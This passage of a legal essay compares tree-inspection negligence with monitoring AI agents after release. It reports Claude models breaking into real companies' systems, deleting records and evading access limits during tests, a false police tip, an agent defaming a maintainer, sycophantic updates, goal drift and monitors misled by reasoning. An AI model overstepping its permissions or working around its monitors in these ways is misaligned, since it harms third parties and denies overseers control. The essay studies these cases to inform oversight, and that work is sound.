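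The rule also makes evidence harder to find. Someone who looks at a tree every year can later say when its leaves thinned or a fungus appeared. If nobody looks, the injured person may have only a stump as evidence. Ivancic's expert had to reconstruct the tree from its stump, and the experts in Tauchert's case could not agree that they had the right stump. Since the injured person has to prove that the defect was visible, the owner's failure to look can help the owner win.

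### If a cheap test could reveal the decay

Neuman rejected a duty to search for hidden decay because it would be too burdensome. That reason would be much weaker if an owner could find rot by holding a cheap detector against the bark, without having to chop into a sound tree, or into someone else's, as Olsen would have had to.

But the price of the detector would be only part of the burden. Suppose a test costs $2 a tree, finds nine out of ten decayed trees, and wrongly flags one sound tree in twenty. Among 1,000 trees, 10 of them decayed, it would flag 9 decayed trees and about 50 sound ones. The tests would cost $2,000, and having a specialist examine all 59 flagged trees at $200 each would add $11,800. The total of $13,800 comes to about $1,530 for each decayed tree found. Leaving aside the cost of felling, Hand's formula would support the test if each of those trees otherwise had more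 than about a 1-in-650 chance of causing a $1 million injury. The risk might be that high beside a busy highway, but probably not deep in a forest.

Under Linde's approach, the injured person would still need evidence that people commonly used the test, unless something about the tree should have aroused suspicion. Owners could therefore go years without having to use a cheap test. Hand's formula involves no such delay, and following common practice is not always a defence.

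New York's rule is harder to predict. Rot that only a detector can find is still "nonvisible", so Jasen's words seem to protect an owner who did not test for it. But McCarthy also accepted constructive notice of what "a reasonable inspection would have revealed", and a reasonable inspection might one day include using a detector.

The third Restatement would probably require the test first on commercial land and for planted trees, where the owner already owes reasonable care. Its rule for a homeowner's native trees does not depend on what an inspection costs, so a cheap test might not change it. A homeowner who ran the test and found rot would have to act because they would know of the risk, but a neighbour who had no detector would not have to act on the same rot.

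## How an AI agent's risk changes after release

A healthy tree may start to rot at any time, so courts expect its owner to inspect it more than once. That reason does not apply directly to AI, because a model's weights, the billions of numbers that the developer sets during training, stay the same until somebody changes them. After ten years, an unaltered model would respond to the same input in much the same way, apart from some built-in randomness. If nothing else about an agent changed either, a second inspection would mostly repeat the first.

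Drift is any change in a system's behaviour or risk after release, whether the system, its setting or its use has changed. The property manager's agent, which handles repairs for rented flats, could drift in several ways.

| What changes | Example | Who is likely to know |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The AI company replaces the model behind the agent | The developer, who may not tell the deployer |
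| Memory or tools | The agent notes that tenants like quick results and starts closing jobs early | Nobody, unless someone reads the notes |
| The text it is working from | Halfway through a long backlog, the agent loses a rule it received at the start | Nobody, unless someone reads the log |
| Permissions | The manager lets the agent pay contractors | The deployer |
| Surroundings or workload | The manager takes on 4,000 older flats | The deployer |

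A deployer that grants an agent new permissions or takes on more work would struggle to argue that it had no reason to inspect the agent again. It may not notice changes to the agent's model, its memory or the text it works from, and most of the research concerns these changes.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning overly agreeable. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

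OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this got through testing. The company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

OpenAI's automated tests of the new version generally had good results, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no test in the release process measured it. Some experts who tried the model by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the good test results and user response, and later called this the wrong decision.

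Over the weekend, staff watched early usage and user feedback, and by Sunday they could see the problem. That night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they started restoring the old version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The expert testers' unease was a warning, though a vague one. At Newcastle, the council lost an inspector's warning about the willow, whereas OpenAI considered its testers' warning but gave more weight to the numbers. A tree surveyor with a similarly vague concern could have ordered a closer examination, and OpenAI could have delayed the launch to test for whatever was bothering the testers.

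OpenAI found the problem quickly, but many people had already encountered it. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. One faulty update can change how a model responds to all of its users within a day or two, whereas a rotten tree endangers only the people beneath it. The episode is only partly comparable to the release of an agent, because ChatGPT was mainly answering people rather than acting for them.

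### Updates the deployer may not hear about

OpenAI admitted that it had told users too little about the update because it expected the effect to be subtle. Customers can also find it hard to learn of other changes. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, but only five documented how a customer could stay on a fixed one. Only two published a central list showing which version each general name, such as "gpt-5", currently pointed to. DeepSeek has offered "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 and has replaced the model behind that name several times.

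None of the nine companies published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model it was serving was the one described in its safety documents. The study covers only what companies disclose, so it cannot show how often they make undisclosed changes. Abraham and Bucknall propose requiring companies to disclose or retest after certain triggers, such as a measured shift in behaviour or a change to a component.

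Besides the weights, a provider can change an agent's system prompt, safety filters, available tools, or the rules that decide which model handles a request after release. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) notes that the version of xAI's model Grok on the social network X ran with an altered system prompt on three occasions in 2025. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third.

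Customers can sometimes see a system's behaviour change after release. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart. The product's name was unchanged, but the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

A deployer can detect some changes cheaply. A language model chooses each piece of text from a list of probabilities, and some providers reveal part of that list. Chauvin and colleagues sent a very short prompt to 189 endpoints (the addresses through which customers reach a model) every hour for more than four months and looked for shifts in the probabilities. On one provider, Fireworks, they found about two likely changes per endpoint per year. Checking one endpoint every hour would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared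 with $146 and $332 for two other methods.

At that price, the burden of detecting a change is close to nothing. But only 23% of the endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, revealed the probabilities. The method also detects harmless hardware changes and cannot show whether a change is dangerous, so it is best used to trigger a fuller test.

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes one such test, in which the deployer checks each update against its own safety and performance standards and blocks any that fail. A deployer can do this only if the provider lets it keep the old version while it tests the new one. The deployer also needs to allow for chance variation in the results, because in tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023, the same version gave a different answer in roughly 3% to 7% of repeats.

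### Long tasks

An agent's behavior can also drift during a single task while its model stays the same. The agent works from its context, the text that contains its instructions and a record of what it has done so far. This text grows with every step.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether agents keep to their instructions as the context grows. They put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund and gave each a goal, such as maximising profit. Over 30 simulated quarters, emails and news articles nudged the agent towards a rival goal, such as cutting carbon emissions, without ever ordering it to switch. The researchers measured drift as

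drift = share of budget invested in line with the goal without pressure − the same share under pressure

An agent that invests 80% of its budget in line with its goal when left alone and 60% under pressure has a drift of 0.2. When given a plain instruction to maximise profit, the four models drifted by between 0.51 and 0.93. With the goals reversed, they still drifted by between 0.25 and 0.37, so they were not simply following a preference for green investments. Describing the assigned goal to the agent as its "one and only goal" nearly eliminated the drift.

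In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit for a while and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, although it was sometimes slow to sell the old ones. All the models were more likely to leave old investments in place than to make bad new ones.

Replacing the temporary phase with meaningless text of the same length removed most of the drift, so context length explained little of it. When the phase instead contained examples of the agent replying in gibberish, drift increased with the number of examples. Agents therefore seem to copy their own earlier behaviour, but most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

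*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 30-step test with newer models and found almost no drift in any of them. But when newer models took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. Across all the experiments, only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. A deployer that switches to a better model partway through a job may therefore keep the old model's mistakes. Both studies used an artificial setting with constant pressure, and neither tested the strongest models of late 2026.

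Longer simulations do not show steady decay either. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes a test in which agents ran a simulated vending machine business. Some runs exceeded 20 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model got stuck in a loop in some runs and rarely recovered. These failures were not clearly linked to how full the model's context was. A deployer that looked only at average performance could miss them.

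Agents can also lose rules when their context grows too long, because the software around the model often replaces older parts with a summary. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) gave seven models a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and later asked them to break it. No model did so while the full rule was in the context, but after the software had summarised the history, they broke it 30% of the time. Without any rule, they took the forbidden action 47% of the time, so summarising removed nearly two-thirds of the rule's effect.

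The agents mostly lost the kind of rules deployers write. Violations of company rules, such as a $100 spending limit, rose by 50 percentage points. Violations of general safety norms, such as the rule against revealing a customer's social security number, rose by 6 points, probably because models learn these norms in training. Chen used very short summaries, and longer ones preserved more of the rules.

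Repeating the rule after each summary took about 47 tokens and brought violations back to zero. Violations also did not rise when the rule was in the system prompt, which the software left intact. Once deployers generally know about this problem, they would have little excuse under Hand's formula for not taking such a small precaution.

### Agents that change themselves

Some agents keep notes on past jobs and consult them later. Others build their own tools, reorganise how they work or retrain their own models. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) found that all of these practices could make an agent less safe.

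In one experiment, a customer service agent with a memory handled 100 rounds of simulated requests, and researchers gave it ten test queries every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when its safety collapsed. The logs showed that it had recently received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and had then started to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings. Ten queries are a small sample, but anyone who read the logs could have found the cause.

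Retraining reduced safety more gradually. The safety scores of two small models trended downwards over 200 steps of training on tasks the models had created themselves. Another round of safety training recovered only part of the loss in one such model.

Another agent reorganised its work to make three attempts at each programming task and combine the results. The share of requests for dangerous code that it refused then fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The step that combined the attempts tended to favour the most detailed answer, even when it was the most harmful. A reviewer who only read the new procedure would probably have approved it, so finding this fault required a test.

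Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, confirmed that memory can make an agent less safe even when its model's weights never change. The agents stored lessons only from harmless tasks, but afterwards all seven models tested carried out more of the harmful requests. In one set of web-browsing tests, the share of harmful requests carried out rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

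Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the extra text alone made the agent carry out more harmful requests. In a second web experiment, GPT-4o carried out 51% of the harmful requests with its stored lessons and 38% when the researchers replaced the lessons with extra instructions of the same length. They think this is because the lessons described how to finish tasks but seldom when to refuse. Adding examples of refusals helped, but the agents then refused some harmless requests too.

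Most of these tests measure how readily an agent obeys a harmful request. The property manager is unlikely to ask for dangerous code, so the refund experiment is a better guide to how its agent might harm a third party. In that experiment, the agent learned a bad habit from a customer's rating, without anyone asking for anything dangerous.

An agent can modify itself without becoming less safe. In *DoppelVet* (2026), an agent updated itself over ten rounds. Without checks, 47% of trials included a harmful update. Methods that judged each proposed version on its own reduced the damage, while comparing versions before accepting a change cut harmful updates to under 1% and preserved about 90% of the opportunities for safe updates. An agent's updates happen at identifiable moments, so a deployer could check each one as it arrives, whereas tree owners have to inspect at intervals because rot has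 no clear starting date.

### More access, new surroundings and more work

An agent can become more dangerous even if its model, memory and instructions stay the same. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, explains that a mistake can do more harm when an agent has more access and its task has higher stakes. If the property manager starts letting its agent pay contractors, an error that once would have produced a wrong note could now send money to the wrong person. In Hand's formula, P is unchanged but L has grown, so a check whose burden was not justified before may be justified now.

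A new setting can also make harmless behavior dangerous. Shao and colleagues describe an agent that built a tool to remove personal details, such as names and phone numbers, from customer records. It later used the tool, unchanged, on medical records and left in ages and postal codes, which could identify patients. OpenAI similarly said that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than they had a year earlier, which made a flattering model more dangerous.

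An agent's risk also grows with the amount of work it does. Suppose the maintenance agent wrongly closes one job in 20,000. At 100 jobs a day, that is about one false entry every 200 days, but at 2,000 jobs a day it is about one every ten days.

### Defects that were there from the start

The one-in-20,000 error need not be the result of any change in the agent. It may have been there on the first day and simply needed enough jobs to appear. If errors occur independently, the chance that a test on 1,000 jobs would miss it is

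(1 − 1/20,000)^1,000 ≈ 95%

More generally, if n tests find no errors, the deployer can be about 95% confident only that the error rate is below 3/n. After 1,000 tests without an error, that limit is about one in 330. The property manager could have tested its agent carefully and still released it with this defect.

To find out whether a mistake comes from an original defect or a later change in the agent, a deployer can run the same job several times on the original version and the current one. If both make the mistake, the defect was probably there from the start. If only the current version does, something has changed. This comparison is possible only if the deployer still has access to the original model and has saved the original instructions and memory.

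The difference could matter in court, although this is an inference from the tree cases. If the defect was there from the start, the parties would argue about how well the deployer tested the agent before using it and monitored it afterwards. A very rare defect might count as undiscoverable, like the flaw in *Noble v Harrison*. If the agent has changed, a good test at release is weak evidence of its later condition, and the parties would instead argue about whether the deployer knew or should have known of the change.

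Companies can classify the same fault differently. For OpenAI, the flattery in GPT-4o was a defect in the new version from its first day, but for a business whose staff already used ChatGPT, it was drift, because a tool they knew had started to behave differently.

### Outward signs, and the decline of visible reasoning

Coulson let Kathleen Hind judge her ash tree largely by its crown. One comparable sign in AI is the visible reasoning that many models write out before they answer or act. A person or another AI system can read it and may notice a bad plan before the agent carries it out.

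Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to catch an agent misbehaving are weakening, some faster than the team had expected. They tracked these properties using UK AISI's tests of frontier models before release. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. The institute's earlier *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 interviews with experts to examine how oversight might deteriorate.

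OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that had learned to predict text better in their initial training also reasoned better without writing out their steps. OpenAI calls its measures imperfect but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. An update that makes an agent more capable could therefore also make its faults harder to notice.

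Asking an agent about its goal is not a reliable substitute for checking its behaviour. In the investment experiment, Arike and colleagues found that the models' stated goals largely matched their measured drift. But Menon and colleagues found that some newer models recognised the right goal and still failed to pursue it properly.

An agent's actions leave evidence besides its written reasoning. Contractors' records would expose the false boiler entries even if the agent had written no reasoning, but only after it had closed the jobs. Visible reasoning might have revealed the plan beforehand. As visible reasoning declines, deployers lose some of their chance to step in before the agent acts.

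## Harm found late: Claude's actions on real websites and an individual's agent in 2026

An agent's log can show what went wrong, but it doesn't protect anyone until someone reads it. In July and August 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found from its own logs that Claude had broken into real organisations' computer systems during security tests. The first break-in had happened in January.

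In all of these cases, Anthropic was testing its own models and no customer was using Claude, so Anthropic was both developer and deployer. The organisations were third parties. No court has ruled on the incidents, so comparing Anthropic with a tree owner is an argument by analogy.

### The security tests

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude received a fictional scenario and had to break into a practice machine to retrieve a piece of secret information. Claude's instructions said that it had no internet access, but the practice environment, which the contractor Irregular had built, was online.

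On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Because of this accident, Anthropic began searching its own logs two days later.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems |
| April | The earliest of the incidents that Anthropic finds in July |
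| 18 July | Claude Haiku 4.5 sends a false tip to a Philadelphia police website |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face incident |
| 23 July | Anthropic begins its search and stops all its cybersecurity tests |
| 24 July | It finds three incidents |
| 27 July | It notifies Irregular and the three organisations |
| August | It finds the January incident |
| 9 September | It publishes the results of a much larger search |
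| 7 October | It tells the Philadelphia police about the tip |

The three incidents found in July came from six of the 141,006 test runs Anthropic searched. In four of those runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. It got into a database holding several hundred rows of the company's live data. In a fuller account in September, Anthropic added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

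Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package in a public software library, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it, including one at a security company, and the model then got into that company's systems. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. It may have stopped by chance, because it usually carried on when Anthropic re-ran it from various points in the log.

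Anthropic could reach only two of the three organisations at first, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic could not count on somebody telling it what had happened, the way an owner whose tree drops a branch on the road usually can.

### What the first search missed

In August, while gathering logs for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed. These logs contained the January incident, in which the model broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. To disclose the problem quickly, Anthropic had used an AI agent to decide which logs to search. The agent missed some tests that also had internet access, so the search could not find incidents in those logs, however well it worked on the others.

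Anthropic then searched about 481 million logs from its security researchers, evaluations, training environments and other sources. The first stage flagged 9.2 million logs, or just under 2%, that had simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those more closely. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

This was staged inspection applied to logs. It found all four known incidents again, which is some evidence that the method works. That result is weaker evidence that there were no others, because the first stage could flag only the signs its designers had thought of.

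### What the existing monitors missed

Anthropic was already monitoring the agents its staff used for coding, and in April it had begun a company-wide effort to improve security. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that this work overlooked evaluations, especially those involving outside contractors. The company watched some high-risk tests as they ran, but it mostly ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of the logs. Six of the 141,006 runs were bad, so a random 1% sample would have missed all six about 94% of the time.

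Anthropic later tested which of its monitors would have caught the three incidents it found in July. Its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents. The filters on a released model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three incidents, and those in its coding tools would have blocked two. These results are encouraging, but it is easier to build a monitor for an accident that has already happened than for a new one.

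Another set of monitors, which read a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to treat the incident as having no real consequences. Even extensive visible reasoning can therefore mislead an inspector. A record of the network connections would have been harder to explain away, because it would have listed real outside addresses regardless of what the model wrote.

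### The contractor's part

Irregular built all four tests. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither knew of it until the July review. It lists precautions that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely: checking every route to the internet before the tests, watching the logs live, and reading more of them afterwards.

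Like Highways England on the A45, Anthropic relied on a contractor for something that outsiders' safety depended on. It also told its models that they had no internet access, though nobody had verified this. Someone could have checked in a few minutes by trying to open an outside web page from the practice machine.

That check has a very small burden in Hand's formula, and it would probably have prevented the harm. Anthropic itself believes none of the incidents would have occurred if the environments had been offline as intended. Causation, on which the claims in *Micklewright* and *Ivancic* failed, would therefore be one of the easier things for an injured company to prove. The company might have more trouble recovering a purely financial loss.

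### What Anthropic could have foreseen

Anyone could see that this kind of test was risky without predicting exactly what Claude would do. The models had instructions to break into a computer, and they were running without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on released models, because the aim was to measure what they could do. The harm they could cause if the environment leaked was obvious from the start, just as the size and position of the lime tree at Witley showed what it could hit.

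The models' behaviour was harder to foresee. Anthropic had earlier reported milder forms of it, including models that took reckless steps to finish a task and models that reasoned their way to treating a harmful action as acceptable. But its pre-release tests had not revealed anything this severe. They had never included a security exercise that gave conflicting signs about whether it was real and could not be solved within its permitted limits.

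The January incident was the best warning, but nobody read its log for at least six months. Anyone who read it in February would have seen that one of Irregular's environments was online. Checking the contractor's other tests would then have been an obvious next step, and would probably have prevented the incidents from April onwards. A review after an accident can stop the same fault from causing another, although it comes too late to prevent the first.

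Live monitoring could have done more, because each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and a person or program watching would usually have had hours to step in. An end-of-week check would have come too late for the organisation concerned.

After OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its cybersecurity tests, it stopped them the day the review began and found the three incidents the next day. This was a good response, but it makes the earlier delay harder to excuse, because a search that produces results in a day would probably have been practical in the spring too.

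### How serious the incidents were

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not behave as its developer intends. Claude had been told it was in a simulation and seemed to believe it. By September, the company had changed its view and found that the models had explained away considerable evidence that the internet was real. It also regretted relying on what Claude said it believed.

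Mythos 5 worried Anthropic most. When researchers re-ran parts of its log with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated copy of the test, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

Anthropic now calls the incidents serious and more severe than any behaviour it had reported before. It does not consider them a new kind of failure, since each model was working on its assigned task and none tried to hide what it had done. It thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out an attack.

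Almost all the public information about these incidents comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in how they look. The change of view in September went against that interest, which makes it more credible. METR has agreed to investigate independently, with access to staff and to logs from outside the period of the incidents.

The open connection was only part of the problem. In August, UK AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it access.

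### What changed

Anthropic paused outside contractors' tests of unreleased models, and briefly paused its own. It then introduced a program that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. If the program detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also extended its routine log reviews to most other internal use of its strongest agents.

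Contractors who test unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now commit to certain practices. They should keep the test environment offline by default and verify this before every test. They should also confirm that the task can be solved, because an agent facing an impossible task often looks for a way around it. They should tell the agent "You should not access the internet" instead of claiming that it has no internet access. A monitor given the limits of the exercise should end any run that crosses them.

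More monitoring helps only if people act on what it finds. In the same August report, Anthropic says its staff sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, and so kept using those environments longer than they should have. Anthropic suspects such flaws contributed to the incidents and is tightening the rules for dismissing these warnings.

### The false murder tip

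On 18 July, five days before the log review began, Claude Haiku 4.5 was doing a different kind of exercise. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that it had to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then carry them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information about open cases. Claude filled in the form, indicating that it might know something about one of the murders.

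The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), the police learned of the tip from Anthropic on 7 October and then found it in the site's records. By then, 81 days had passed. Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026) reports that the police complained that nobody had told them for months. They called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to The Business Times's *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026).

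Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published two days after the company told the police, groups the tip with other misbehaviour. Claude had also exploited a basic software flaw, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and evaded limits in the tool it used to fetch web pages. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the break-ins.

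That seems a fair description of the outcome. But if an investigator had received the tip, it could have wasted police time or raised a family's hopes. The website's spam filter, which Anthropic did not control, prevented this. A negligence claim would fail because there was no damage.

The problem was foreseeable from the instructions. Some web forms go to the police, hospitals or people in distress, and an agent that invents and performs tasks on random pages will eventually submit one. Anthropic could have used copies of the pages, or let the agent fill in forms but blocked it from submitting them.

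Telling the agent to stop before sending might not have worked. Fortune describes a separate case in which Claude submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping first. A technical block would have been more reliable, and Anthropic has since adopted a drastic one by cutting off web access in all its internal tests (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*).

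Reading the logs the next day would not have stopped the tip, but Anthropic could then have asked the police to delete it before anyone relied on it. Prompt reporting matters as much as prompt discovery, because a deployer that finds a false report within a day but tells the police two months later leaves them no better off than one that takes two months to find it.

### The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh

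Anthropic has security staff, automated monitors and an outside investigator. In the second case, one person let an agent run with hardly any supervision.

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a popular charting program, as a volunteer. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun offered a small improvement to its code. PC Gamer reported that Shambaugh turned it down because the task was open only to human contributors. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice, according to Willison (2026). Shambaugh called the post a defamatory 1,100-word rant in his own account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog).

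It was not obvious that an agent had acted alone. Shambaugh examined its activity on GitHub, the website where programmers share code, and found that it had worked at regular intervals for 59 hours. It had published the post eight hours into that stretch. A person would have needed to sleep, and could hardly have researched and written the posts so quickly.

About a week later, the agent's operator came forward anonymously. In another post on The Shamblog, Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. The operator's account can't be verified because nobody outside has seen the agent's full logs. Shambaugh's figures are one well-informed victim's judgement, but his evidence points mostly towards the agent having acted on its own.

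### How closely the operator supervised it

The operator described the project as a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, and had its own accounts on a machine separate from the operator's personal data. The operator took much more care to protect themselves from the agent than to protect anyone else.

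The operator says they gave the agent little guidance and answered its questions in five to ten words. When it reported comments from other programmers, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They say they did not tell it to attack Shambaugh and did not read the post before it went out. In one sentence of the statement, they write that they "did tell it what to say", but the surrounding text suggests this is probably a slip for "did not". The Decoder also took the operator to be denying any part in starting the post.

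The operator had told the agent to blog often about its work so that they could read the blog instead of receiving messages. The blog therefore served as a log, but the public could read each post as soon as the operator could. Checking it daily would have revealed the attack only after it was published.

The operator also switched between models from several companies, so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. This weakened any monitoring by those companies for signs of trouble, which gave the operator more reason to watch the agent themselves.

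### Whether a check would have prevented the attack

OpenClaw agents have a file that describes their personality. This agent's file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions and not to back down if it was right. The file contained no instruction to harm anyone, and its rules included not being an "asshole". An ordinary reader of the file might not have predicted a personal attack, but could have expected the agent to handle rejection badly.

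The file also included an invitation for the agent to edit it. The operator could not say when the lines about standing firm and free speech had appeared or changed. Shambaugh thinks the truth is probably somewhere between the operator writing a combative file and the agent gradually making it combative.

Who wrote the lines affects what an inspection would have achieved. If the operator wrote them, they knew about them from the first day and had nothing to discover. If the agent added them, checking the file every few days could have revealed the change, provided it came early enough. Longterm Wiki's *OpenClaw Matplotlib Incident (2026)* (2026) dates the agent's account to 31 January, only ten days before the incident began. Even monthly inspections, far more frequent than a tree needs, could have missed the whole episode.

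Requiring approval before each post would have been a better precaution. Reading 1,100 words takes about five minutes, and the operator would have seen that the post was a personal attack on a named volunteer. If that was too much work, they could have let the agent publish only technical notes, or kept the blog private. Courts may consider an owner's resources, but one person could have taken any of these precautions. They would have reduced the independence that the experiment was meant to study, but it is hard to see why a stranger should be harmed to preserve it.

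After the post appeared, the agent told its operator that it was getting negative feedback on the matplotlib discussion, where it had posted the link. This gave the operator at least a strong reason to read the post, and arguably actual notice of the harm. The operator replied only that the agent "should act more professional". The agent later published an apology, but the attack stayed online, and the operator kept the agent running for six days after it appeared.

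Stopping the agent at that point would not have undone the publication, but removing the post could have limited its spread. Shambaugh limited the damage himself by writing a public reply the same day. He already knew how such agents worked and doubts that the next thousand people will be as well prepared. Both defamation and negligence law bear on whether a deployer is legally responsible for what an agent publishes by itself.

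Slow discovery was the problem for the companies that Claude broke into, but Shambaugh noticed the attack almost at once. His difficulty was not knowing whom to tell. A neighbour who sees a rotten tree can usually find its owner, but Shambaugh had to ask everyone running an OpenClaw agent to check whether this one was theirs.

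## A monitored fleet with specific defects: Waymo in 2026

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent Alphabet, owns its taxis, and anyone hit by one would know whose it was. The company knows which software each car is running and monitors how it drives. It has much better records than the operator of MJ Rathbun had, but its AI system can also physically injure people. In November 2026, several cars drove into closed freeway lanes, California banned Waymo's cars from its freeways, and the company stopped freeway rides across the United States.

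Waymo had already recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June for a similar fault. The case therefore mostly concerns what a deployer must do once it knows of a defect. A recall or a ban is not a finding of negligence. Applying the tree cases to Waymo is an argument by analogy.

### Stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a notice to the federal car safety regulator, traces a series of illegal passes to a software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up buses, and the new release changed how the cars predicted other vehicles' movements. Some cars then stopped for a school bus, calculated that they were in its way, and drove on while its lights were still flashing.

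Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September. In October its engineers investigated a rise in these cases and found the cause. Between 5 and 17 November the company installed a fix in all 3,067 affected cars. By then the cars had received 12 citations, but there had been no collisions.

Waymo completed a full repair eight weeks after the first event, which is quick by the standards of the tree cases, but outsiders had noticed the problem too. The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation in October after a media report of one incident. In late November, NHTSA's *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025) asked Waymo about a letter from the Austin school district, which had listed 19 incidents and wanted the cars off the road at pick-up and drop-off times. According to The Robot Report, five of these incidents happened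 after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem. *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reports that Waymo refused to suspend the service because it believed its recent fixes were sufficient.

The incidents continued. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining two that happened in Austin in January 2026 and has not yet determined the cause. In November 2026, NHTSA began reviewing whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA knew of had happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

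The repair did not end the problem, but it may have reduced it. The fault had existed for only about two months before the repair, and up to a year passed afterwards. If there were ten incidents a month before the repair and two a month after it, there would be 20 in the two months before and 24 in the year after. Most incidents would then come after the repair even though it had cut the monthly rate by 80%. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) adds that Waymo reports no citations since March.

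### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers the spring freeway incidents. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) summarises the company's November filing.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents, cars drive past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved how the cars respond to closures |
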